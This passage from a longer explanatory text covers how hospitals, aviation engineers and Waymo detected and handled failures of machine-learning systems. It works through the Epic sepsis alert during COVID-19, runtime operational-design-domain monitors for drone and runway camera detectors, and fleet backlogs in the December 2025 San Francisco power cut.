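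Kamran and colleagues cite a later finding that seems to favour the second explanation but doesn't settle the matter. The model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If COVID-19 had added five points to every infected patient's score, the AUROC among those patients would have stayed the same while far more of them passed the threshold of 6.

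### Twice as many alerts, with better or worse accuracy

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by sepsis. The table compares an ordinary day at an imaginary hospital with two days that each have twice as many alerts but the same number of patients.

| | Ordinary day | Sicker patients | Changed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts with a score of 6 to 20 | 80 | 120 | 120 |
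| Sepsis among them | 8 (10%) | 12 (10%) | 6 (5%) |
| Alerts with a score above 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Sepsis among them | 12 (60%) | 48 (60%) | 12 (15%) |
| All alerts | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| False alarms | 80 | 140 | 182 |
| PPV | 20% | 30% | 9% |

When patients are sicker, the chance of sepsis at each score stays the same, but more patients have high scores, so the PPV rises from 20 to 30 percent. When the link between symptoms and sepsis changes, the PPV falls to 9 percent. The hospital cannot tell these two days apart from the number of alerts or the distribution of scores above the threshold, because both are identical. It has to compare how often sepsis followed a given score before and during the pandemic, preferably with separate figures for patients with and without COVID-19.

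The nurses have reason to complain on both days. Even when each alert is more likely to be correct, they have to deal with 140 false alarms instead of 80.

The right response depends on which change occurred. If the patients are sicker, the hospital can raise the alert threshold so that only scores above 20 trigger an alert. That leaves 80 alerts, fewer than on an ordinary day, and still catches 48 of the 60 sepsis cases that the old threshold would have flagged. If the link has changed, the same step leaves 80 alerts, of which only 12 are correct, so pausing the alerts makes more sense. Retraining would take longer, and rules about updates may apply where the law treats the model as a medical device.

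### Monitoring when the outcome arrives late

Hospitals have no instrument that measures sepsis the way Melbourne's meters measure electricity use. Singh says in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterward, but it is often unclear while it unfolds.

Even the final record of who had sepsis depends on what the doctors did. Sepsis-3, a definition that researchers often use, counts a case when a patient's organs begin to fail around the time that doctors order a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and give antibiotics. If an alert leads to early antibiotics that prevent organ failure, it will look like a false alarm. An incorrect alert can also look correct if it prompts a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter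 Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, warn that such changes in doctors' behaviour can inflate a model's measured accuracy. A severely ill COVID-19 patient who received antibiotics as a precaution could also be wrongly counted as a sepsis case, so outcome records from April 2020 need careful reading.

Billing rules can change the records as well. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites a study in which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after new American payment codes for sepsis were introduced.

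Hospitals can watch several indirect measures in the meantime, and the alert rate is the easiest to track. In the 24 hospitals, the number of alerts per day stayed between 863 and 983 in every week through the week of the first COVID-19 case, and the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 percent. With alarms set just outside these ranges, the alarm for the share would have gone off in the second week, when it reached 10.6 percent, and the alarm for the number would have gone off in the third. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth. The share rose first because the wards were emptying, while the number of alerts had not yet risen. A single hospital would need wider limits because its figures fluctuate more than the combined figures for 24.

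The distribution of scores also shows how patients below the alert threshold are scoring. If the typical score rises from 2 to 5, the number of alerts may hardly change, but a small further rise would trigger many more.

Monitoring a model's inputs can show that the patients, or the tests they receive, have become unusual. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a monitor that compared hospital data over a rolling 14-day window. Its test periods included the start of the pandemic and changes in how often one hospital ran two kinds of blood test. The number and timing of tests matter because a model can learn from a doctor's decision to order one. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86 percent of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. If a hospital starts running a test on every admitted patient,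 risk scores may rise even though the patients are no sicker. Monitoring inputs cannot show whether the relationship between fever and sepsis has changed.

Monitoring worked in Michigan because staff reported the problem. Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to note when the model's predictions disagree with their own judgement. They want hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell staff what came of their reports. A nurse can notice that a ward has filled with patients who have a new virus, even if the model has no input for it and nobody listed it beforehand. But staff notice excess alerts much more readily than missing ones, because a missing alert gives them nothing to complain about. Ostermayer and colleagues found that 3,180 of the 5,433 Houston visits with sepsis had no alert.

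Reviewing a random sample of charts can fill part of this gap. Doctors read the records and decide which patients had sepsis. In the imaginary hospital, 50 charts with alerts would contain about 15 cases if the patients were sicker and four or five if the link had changed. A hospital that took ten or more cases as a sign of sicker patients would be wrong less than one time in 20 under either explanation. At 15 minutes a chart, the review takes twelve and a half hours, which a hospital could probably spare even in a crisis. Detecting smaller changes takes much larger samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in PPV from 20 to 15 percent, reviewers would need about 900 charts from each period.

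The sample should also include patients without alerts, especially those just below the threshold. Sepsis occurred in 2.3 percent of the Houston visits without an alert, so a random sample of 100 such visits would contain about two cases.

Reviewers have to agree beforehand on what counts as a correct alert, including the time window and the definition of sepsis. The Houston alerts had a PPV of 7.6 percent for sepsis in the next six hours and 31.4 percent for sepsis at any time during the hospital visit. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 visits. Depending on the definition, 1.2 to 2.9 percent of the visits involved sepsis, and the AUROC of the model's second version ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. If a hospital changed its definition during a pandemic, it could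 mistake the effect of the new definition for a change in the model's accuracy.

### Ordinary screening as the fallback

Before COVID-19 appeared, a hospital could already have made a plan for pausing its sepsis alert. Finlayson and colleagues provide a checklist of changes that can make a clinical model less reliable, including new laboratory equipment, new software, seasonal illness and new diseases. The checklist works much like the office team's guide words. A team that used it could have asked what the model would do if many patients had fevers not caused by bacteria, as happens in a bad influenza season.

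When the alerts stop, doctors and nurses look for sepsis by examining patients, ordering blood tests and applying simple rules about temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells. Treatment is delayed for patients whom the model would have flagged sooner. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4 percent increase in mortality.

In Michigan the harm was probably small, because doctors rarely learned anything new from the first version. Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalisations there between October 2018 and December 2020. In 84.8 percent of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge included, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the definition, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, with only scores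 from before the first relevant order. Before that first order the PPV was 5 percent, and 4.9 percent of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so an early alert gave doctors almost no information. These figures are averages over more than two years at one hospital, so they do not show how the model performed in April 2020.

Kamran and colleagues had scores up to December 2020, which shows that the software kept calculating them after the pause. This is useful in a fallback because scores that nobody sees cannot influence treatment, so the hospital gets cleaner evidence about the model's accuracy and can judge when to turn the alerts back on. Michigan eventually did so, and the first version of the model triggered the alerts until the second replaced it in November 2024.

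Muting, a milder option than a pause, suppresses further alerts about the same patient for a number of hours after each alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculate that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts from the second version, though it would not make them more accurate. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at three hospitals around Boston and found that an eight-hour mute cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53 when they judged every score separately. They suggest that an early false alarm can suppress a later, correct one about the same patient.

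Pausing the second version would probably do more harm than pausing the first. In the validation by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the second version had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 even on scores calculated before doctors' first relevant order, and its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. The researchers would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Hospitals that depend on such alerts should regularly practise ordinary screening, for the same reason that a chiller plant should sometimes run on its old rules.

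### The second version at four health systems

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each retrained it locally. For a fair comparison, they set each system's threshold so that the model flagged 60 percent of sepsis cases before onset.

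| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but results differed widely between sites. A good AUROC does not guarantee a good PPV. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a larger share of alerts were false there than in Oregon, where sepsis was about three times as common.

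Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that sepsis already present when patients arrive at the emergency department is easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward. The first version had similar trouble with complicated patients. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

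Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, which in effect puts those patients outside the operational design domain. In Michigan, 30 percent of the visits with sepsis fell into this group, compared with 10 percent at Emory. If a crisis slowed a hospital's laboratory, more of its patients would go without a usable score, even if the patients had not changed.

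Differences between hospitals suggest what may happen when one hospital's patients change. A general hospital that suddenly receives mostly complicated cases will resemble the harder sites more than its own past. The comparison probably understates the problem, because each of the four hospital systems had retrained the model on its own patients, and nobody can do that in the first week of a pandemic.

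If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own threshold of 14, the model would have flagged fewer than 60 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases. Nurses would also have received fewer alerts, so their reports would probably not have revealed the mistake.

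## Aircraft camera systems that check their own operating conditions

Hospital staff can review charts days later to find out whether an alert still works, but during a landing there are only seconds to check the camera software's output and no correct answers to compare it with. Engineers therefore try to judge from the flight conditions and the image itself whether to rely on that output. They have tried this on two single-task systems, one that detects people below an unmanned aircraft so that it does not land on them and one that finds the runway in pictures taken during an approach.

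Both systems use versions of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of neural networks that draw a box around each object they detect and give each box a confidence score. Engineers can check some small networks exhaustively, but they can't do this for a network whose input is an image of more than a million pixels.

### From a written domain to running checks

The German Aerospace Center built its person detector with air taxis in mind, which would land on marked pads called vertiports and must not land while anyone is on the pad. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) give the detector an operational design domain of 20 to 50 metres above the ground, at up to 10 metres a second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical and the aircraft inside set boundaries on one airfield. They based these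 limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. The aircraft may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres a second, so it can exceed the detector's limits while staying well within its own.

Each limit applies to something the aircraft can measure, in place of a condition on the image. Checks on the image cover light, haze and the state of the camera.

| Condition for a usable picture | Measurement | Running check |
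|---|---|---|
| People appear at a familiar size | Satellite altitude minus ground height from a map | 20 to 50 m |
| Little motion blur | Speed | At most 10 m/s |
| View from above | Tilt of the aircraft | Within 10° of vertical |
| Familiar background | Position | Inside the boundaries |
| Enough light, but not too much | Average brightness | Range in the training images |
| No haze, enough contrast | Colour saturation and entropy | Range in the training images |
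| Clean, focused lens | Share of pixels on an edge | Range in the training images |

Entropy measures how evenly the picture uses the 256 shades of grey:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of pixels with shade i. A picture that uses all the shades equally has an entropy of 8, and a uniformly grey one has an entropy of 0. To set the allowed ranges, the researchers calculate each property for every training image and cut off the extreme values. A switch then marks the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if both the flight conditions and the image pass.

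Torens, Gupta and colleagues automate part of this work in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. An engineer enters the ranges in a modelling tool, along with narrower warning limits, such as 25 and 45 metres for altitude. For each limit, software creates a rule that triggers when a reading crosses that limit. The researchers tried the rules on logs from real drone flights and on simulated flights of a 737 that they deliberately steered outside its domain.

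Engineers still have to match each quantity in the ODD to the right column in the flight log by hand, which is error-prone. For example, the ODD gives altitude in metres above the ground, but the log gives it in millimetres above sea level. A drone flying 30 metres above an airfield at 180 metres elevation would log 210,000. If an engineer forgot to convert the units, the upper limit of 50 would trigger constantly and the lower limit of 20 would never trigger. People would notice the constant alarm on the first flight, but they might not notice for years that the lower limit wasn't working.

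Some conditions have no sensor. An engineer can write "light rain only" into an ODD, but checking that limit in flight requires a droplet size and a rain rate, or a weather report from outside the aircraft. Torens and colleagues hold that nobody can use the learned component safely if no sensor can establish a condition or the sensor for it has failed.

### Twelve flights over mannequins

In October 2022, the German researchers flew a six-rotor drone twelve times over two vertiports and a group of containers that stood in for buildings, with mannequins in place of people. On six of the flights, they deliberately broke at least one limit of the ODD, for example by flying the drone at 80 metres or at 15 metres a second, or by tilting its camera by 45 degrees. On the last flight, they covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape.

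The flights produced 6,993 images, and the researchers marked the mannequins by hand in a random sample of 587. Over all flights, 74 percent of the detector's boxes were correct (its precision), and it found 51 percent of the mannequins (its recall). When the researchers counted only images taken within the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle, precision rose to 96 percent and recall to 87 percent.

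The limits therefore separate good conditions from bad ones, although the size of the improvement depends on how many flights fell outside them. Even within the ODD, the detector missed about one mannequin in eight. An aircraft hovering over the pad can take up to 15 pictures a second, but the extra pictures help only if the misses vary from one picture to the next, and the detector may miss a person in grey clothes on grey concrete every time.

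The flight with tape on the lens stayed within the limits on altitude, speed and angle, so those checks could not have revealed the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure did. It was at most 0.01 with the tape on and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have caught every blurred picture. This is a good result for one kind of blur, but the researchers designed the monitor with blur in mind.

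The monitors were not connected to the autopilot. In the proposed design, a pilot sees a warning light and a count of the images rejected in the last 30 seconds, then decides what to do. The detector and its monitors shared one computer, but certification would require independent hardware. All the flights took place in good daylight at one airfield, so the tests did not cover rain, fog or dusk.

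The ODD also stops 20 metres above the ground. If someone walks onto the pad when the aircraft is at 15 metres, the detector is already outside its domain. In *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Schirmer and Durak propose keeping several models, each trained for a different altitude range, and switching between them. They treat an ODD as a list of conditions that are each true or false, and a model may be used only while all of its conditions are true. At each step, the software works out which states the aircraft could reach next and activates enough models to cover them. The same method can switch between altimeters. In their example, a laser altimeter works up to 30 metres and a satellite-based one from 15 metres upwards, so the aircraft can switch anywhere between those heights. If no component covers a state, the designers have to add one or prevent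 the aircraft from entering that state.

### Where the ODD, the training data and the model disagree

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three domains for a runway detector. One is its operational design domain (ODD), which includes a cone of permitted approaches. The aircraft must be between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. The ODD also limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, and requires clear daylight and exactly one fully visible runway with the usual markings.

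The training distribution covers images like those the model learned from. The model scope is the set of images the model gets right. Nobody can map the model scope completely, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image. The three domains can differ in several ways.

| Inside the ODD? | Like the training images? | Model correct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | An ordinary approach on which the box fits the runway badly |
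| Yes | No | Yes | A camera slightly out of focus in clear weather, with the runway still found |
| Yes | No | No | The same camera, with the runway missed |
| No | Yes | Either | An approach just outside the cone, if the training set contains similar ones |
| No | No | Yes | Thick fog, with the runway still found |

The fourth row nearly applied to this model. The researchers used a public collection of synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, and only 64 percent of its 12,212 training images lay inside the cone. They removed the images outside it, trained the model on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and kept images of five other runways for validation.

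Different problems call for different monitors. Checks on altitude and angle can enforce the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Checks on the image can detect pictures unlike the training data. To find errors on ordinary pictures, a monitor has to examine the model's output or internal calculations.

### Detecting unfamiliar images from confidence or distance

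The simplest such monitor uses the model's confidence. A network that sorts images into classes gives each class k a raw score z_k and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Hodge and colleagues credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with using it to identify unfamiliar inputs. An engineer runs the network on images it classifies correctly, finds the confidence that 99 percent of them exceed, and sets the monitor to reject any image with a lower confidence.

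Suppose the classes are person, vehicle and bare ground, and the confidence threshold is 70 percent. The monitor accepts an image with scores of 4, 1 and 0 because its confidence is 94 percent. It rejects an image with scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 because its confidence is 51 percent.

The percentage depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94 percent, although all of them are low. A variant called the energy score avoids this weakness by using the logarithm of Σ e^(z_j), which is 4.1 for the first set of scores and −5.9 for the second.

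Confidence scores also cannot reveal a missed object, because the detector produces no box and therefore no score. The runway system can treat an empty result as a fault because its ODD requires one runway in every picture, but the person detector cannot, because the pad is normally empty.

The other method measures how far an image is from the training images inside the network. Before a network produces its answer, it converts the picture into a list of numbers called features, written h here. The engineer runs the training images through the network and calculates the mean μ of their features and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new image is

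d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

If there are several classes, the engineer calculates the distance to each class's mean and uses the smallest. The monitor rejects the image if that distance is above a threshold.

With two features that each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the formula becomes

d² = (h₁² − 1.8h₁h₂ + h₂²) / 0.19

An image with features (2, 2) scores 4.2, and one with features (2, −2) scores 80. If the features follow a bell curve, 99 percent of familiar images score below 9.2, so the monitor accepts (2, 2) and rejects (2, −2). The values 2 and −2 are each unremarkable, but their combination is new, as with the night shelter in the imaginary office.

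The German team applied this formula to the four image properties in its monitor, not to internal features. Dario and colleagues used a simpler internal check. They recorded the values in the network's last layer for correct detections, grouped similar values and set numerical limits around each group. Their monitor flags a detection whose values fall outside every group's limits.

Checks that compare internal features can also miss some changes, because the network learned those features for a particular task. If it has learned to ignore some detail, two pictures that differ only in that detail will have the same features, so no measure of distance between features can tell them apart.

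### Results on new runways, in fog and with a noisy camera

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted the model as wrong if it missed the runway or drew a false box. A box was correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 percent of the total area the two covered. The model was wrong on 20 percent of the images. The researchers then added artificial fog, blur and noise.

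The table converts their results into two percentages for each monitor, the share of the model's errors it caught and the share of correct outputs it wrongly rejected. The image monitor checks the same four properties as the German one, and the internal monitor checks the network's last layer.

| Test images | Model wrong | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: correct results rejected | Internal monitor: errors caught | Internal monitor: correct results rejected |
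|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of the model's errors and correct results. On unaltered images, the image monitor did hardly better than this, while the internal monitor did clearly better. In heavy fog, the image monitor rejected almost every image, although the model was still correct on 71 percent of the images. Detecting fog rather than errors can still be useful, because this ODD excludes fog and the test images came with no weather data for a direct check.

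Heavy noise had the opposite effect on the internal monitor, which rejected nearly half the correct results and let through almost all the errors. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network they check, so anything that disturbs the network can disturb them too. They recommend filtering out unfamiliar images first and using the internal monitor only on the rest.

The check on the approach cone caught 23 percent of the errors on unaltered images and rejected 20 percent of the correct results, so the model was almost as reliable outside the cone as inside it. The German detector performed much worse outside its operational design domain, possibly because its pilots deliberately went far beyond the limits.

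On unaltered images, the three monitors together caught 48 percent of the errors but also rejected 39 percent of the correct results. Of the images that passed all three, 18 percent still gave wrong results, compared with 20 percent when there was no monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. The images and disturbances were artificial, so real fog and real cameras may give different results.

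### One false alarm every ten seconds

Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects only 1 percent of good frames, far fewer than any monitor in the table, and the camera takes ten frames a second. Then

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 false alarms per second

or one every ten seconds on average. An approach of one minute has 600 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of completing it without a false alarm would be 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. To interrupt only one approach in a thousand, the monitor could wrongly reject fewer than two frames in a million.

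Designers usually reduce false alarms by having the system act only after several alarms in a row. If frames are independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms is 0.01³, or one in a million, so the fallback would take over needlessly about once in 28 hours of flight. The rule delays a true alarm by 0.2 seconds if the monitor recognises the problem in every frame.

But successive frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. Glare that causes a false alarm in one frame is probably still there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, false alarms come in runs that last ten frames on average. An overall rate of 1 percent then means that a run starts every 1,000 frames, or 100 seconds, on average. Of these runs, 0.9², or 81 percent, last at least three frames, so the fallback would take over needlessly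 about every two minutes rather than every 28 hours.

The rule would have to require 67 successive alarms to get back to 28 hours. That takes almost seven seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 10 metres a second covers more than 60 metres.

Requiring successive alarms also works badly if the monitor detects a real problem only some of the time. At ten frames a second, a monitor that detects the problem in 80 percent of frames, each independent of the others, takes about half a second on average to produce three alarms in a row. At 30 percent, it takes about five seconds. The German design's count of rejected images over 30 seconds tolerates gaps, but at the same frame rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the count would average three when nothing was wrong, so the pilot needs to know what count should cause concern.

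Combining checks that raise false alarms for different reasons helps more than repeating the same check. For example, glare can affect every camera frame for several seconds, but it does not affect the altimeter.

Hodge and colleagues want developers to set numerical requirements for such detectors, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. For a camera, the requirement should also limit false alarms per hour of flight, because in the example above, one monitor interrupts a flight about 800 times as often as another with the same error rate per frame.

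### Whether a monitor can detect anything unfamiliar

No monitor that judges images one at a time can detect every change. Any such monitor accepts some set of images, and if a fault makes the camera deliver only images from that set, the monitor will never signal, however much the stream has changed. For example, if a camera froze on a picture of an empty pad, every frame would look normal, and the detector would correctly report that the frame contained nobody, even while a person walked across the real pad.

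*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* warns that inputs from conditions the designers left out of the operational design domain (ODD) "may not be detectable through operational monitoring". If the designers had known what to measure, they would have included it in the ODD. According to the paper, such inputs may still be detectable when the model's output falls outside its permitted range. A processing error can also make an input look normal, as when an altitude of 20,000 feet reaches the model as 2,000. For these errors, the paper suggests comparing the input with one from an independent source.

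Engineers do not need to detect every conceivable change, because a single task and a physical operational design domain (ODD) restrict what a correct result can look like. When an aircraft descends from 50 metres to 20, the landing pad should become two and a half times as wide in the picture. If the picture has frozen, the pad stays the same size, so comparing the image with the altimeter reveals the fault. A runway has a surveyed position, so the aircraft's position and attitude determine where the runway should appear in the image. A bounding box anywhere else is wrong, whatever the cause. Dario and colleagues mention similar checks on the shape and position of boxes and on objects that suddenly appear or disappear, and note that designing these checks takes expert knowledge of the application.

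Such checks, like the office's carbon dioxide alarm, work without a list of possible causes. They have a drawback in the runway system, which is meant to calculate the aircraft's position from the picture. If engineers check the result against satellite navigation, the two sources are no longer fully independent, and engineers cannot tell from a disagreement which one is wrong.

The reply is more convincing for runways than for people. An ODD can limit the altitude and the light, but not what people on the pad wear or carry, or whether they are lying down. Engineers could partly avoid this problem by having the aircraft land only if the pad looks as it does when empty, but puddles, leaves and shadows would then cause false alarms. Torens and colleagues point out that a false detection is not immediately dangerous if the aircraft can wait or land elsewhere, but warn that many at once could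 use up these alternatives, and that an attacker might cause them deliberately.

### European guidance on machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. Level 0 covers automated information processing with no link to decisions. In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA describes Level 1 systems as assisting people and Level 2 systems as making decisions or acting under human oversight. At Level 3, people have little or no opportunity to intervene in real time. The German person detector belongs to Level 1 as long as it only informs a pilot. If it could abort a landing by itself, its level might change even if the neural network stayed the same.

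EASA's current guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications is a concept paper from March 2024. Under this guidance, applicants should list the parameters of the learned component's operational design domain (ODD) and relate them to the operating conditions of the whole system. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. Checking altitude alone would therefore not be enough if the pictures no longer resembled the training data. The system should also monitor its outputs and their confidence, record data for later investigation, and warn the user early enough to act.

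Torens and colleagues find it is still an open question whether a learned component may resume work after a fallback has replaced it. If the component has to stay off, a monitor with frequent false alarms will make it almost useless, but if it can return at once, control may switch back and forth during a landing. At the chiller plants, only a person could turn the learned controller back on, which prevented this switching, but a pilot on approach has less time to look for the cause of the fallback.

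A concept paper is guidance, not a regulation. EASA published a formal proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, which would add this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

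Industry bodies are writing a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate document on reinforcement learning, the method behind the Syracuse office controller, with a target of June 2027.

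## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo's taxis have no driver on board, and a small remote staff responds to requests from the whole fleet, whereas a pilot who gets a warning from a camera monitor has only one aircraft to look after. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco prompted more requests than the staff could handle, and cars waiting for responses helped to block the streets.

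### From the first dark signal to the suspension of service

The power cut followed a fire at a substation and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went out. Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) described how the company's cars deal with a dark signal. They treat it as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and then wait for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

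In January 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, asked for details, and Waymo (2026) gave it a timeline. Two weeks later, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added records from the city's fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 noon | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble | Waymo |
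| 2:20 p.m. | First fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car in the way of a fire crew; one is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
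| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled cars | SFMTA |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

### Waymo's figures and the city's records

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company would not say at a hearing on 9 January how many cars had stalled. According to figures it released three weeks later, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself.

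The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm because it includes cars held up by ordinary traffic and doesn't show where or for how long each car stood. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both mistake it for the number of stalled cars, which they give as more than 1,500. That is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area.

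The city counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked buses or trams. The true numbers are probably higher because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city's records show at least four such incidents. SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

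The explanation for the backlog comes only from Waymo. Before the company gave it, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* had suggested other possible causes, including a loss of wireless contact and cars that rejected the advice they received. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo's accounts do not mention lost connections. Determining how much lost connections contributed would require the company's logs.

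### One dark signal and thousands at once

Waymo's designers had foreseen dark signals and given the cars a sensible rule for them. The confirmation checks had also worked in smaller power cuts. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor on each car, like those on the German drone, would probably not have helped, because every dark junction was a condition the car could handle. The problem was that many cars needed the same few people at once. A team that applied the guide word "more" to dark signals might have asked about this.

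Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several things that the design treats as separate. The following example shows how large the effect can be. Apart from the fleet size, which is close to the real one, its numbers are invented. The number of operators a fleet keeps busy is

cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

On an ordinary day, suppose each of 800 cars asks for help once every ten hours and each answer takes one minute. That gives 800 × 0.1 × 1/60, or 1.3 operators. In a power cut, suppose each car meets a dark signal every five minutes and asks at half of them. Each car now makes six requests an hour, and the fleet needs 800 × 6 × 1/60, or 80 operators. (The exact figure is nearer 73, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not meet new signals.)

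If cars asked for help independently, ten or more requests would be open at once for less than a minute a year, so ten operators would seem more than enough to a manager who looked only at ordinary days. The power cut makes all the cars ask at once, so this calculation no longer applies. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, give a similar warning about overlapping sensors in one car. Their formula for combining the sensors leaves out common causes of failure, which engineers have to model separately.

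Now suppose 20 operators are available. That is roughly the share 800 cars would get of the 70 operators whom KQED reports for about 3,000 Waymo cars nationwide. Together they answer 20 requests a minute. A car drives for ten minutes on average before it asks, waits W minutes for an operator, and then needs one minute for the answer. Once the queue has settled,

20 × (10 + W + 1) = 800

so W is 29 minutes. At any moment 600 of the 800 cars are standing still. If all the signals went dark at once, half the fleet would have stopped within about 11 minutes.

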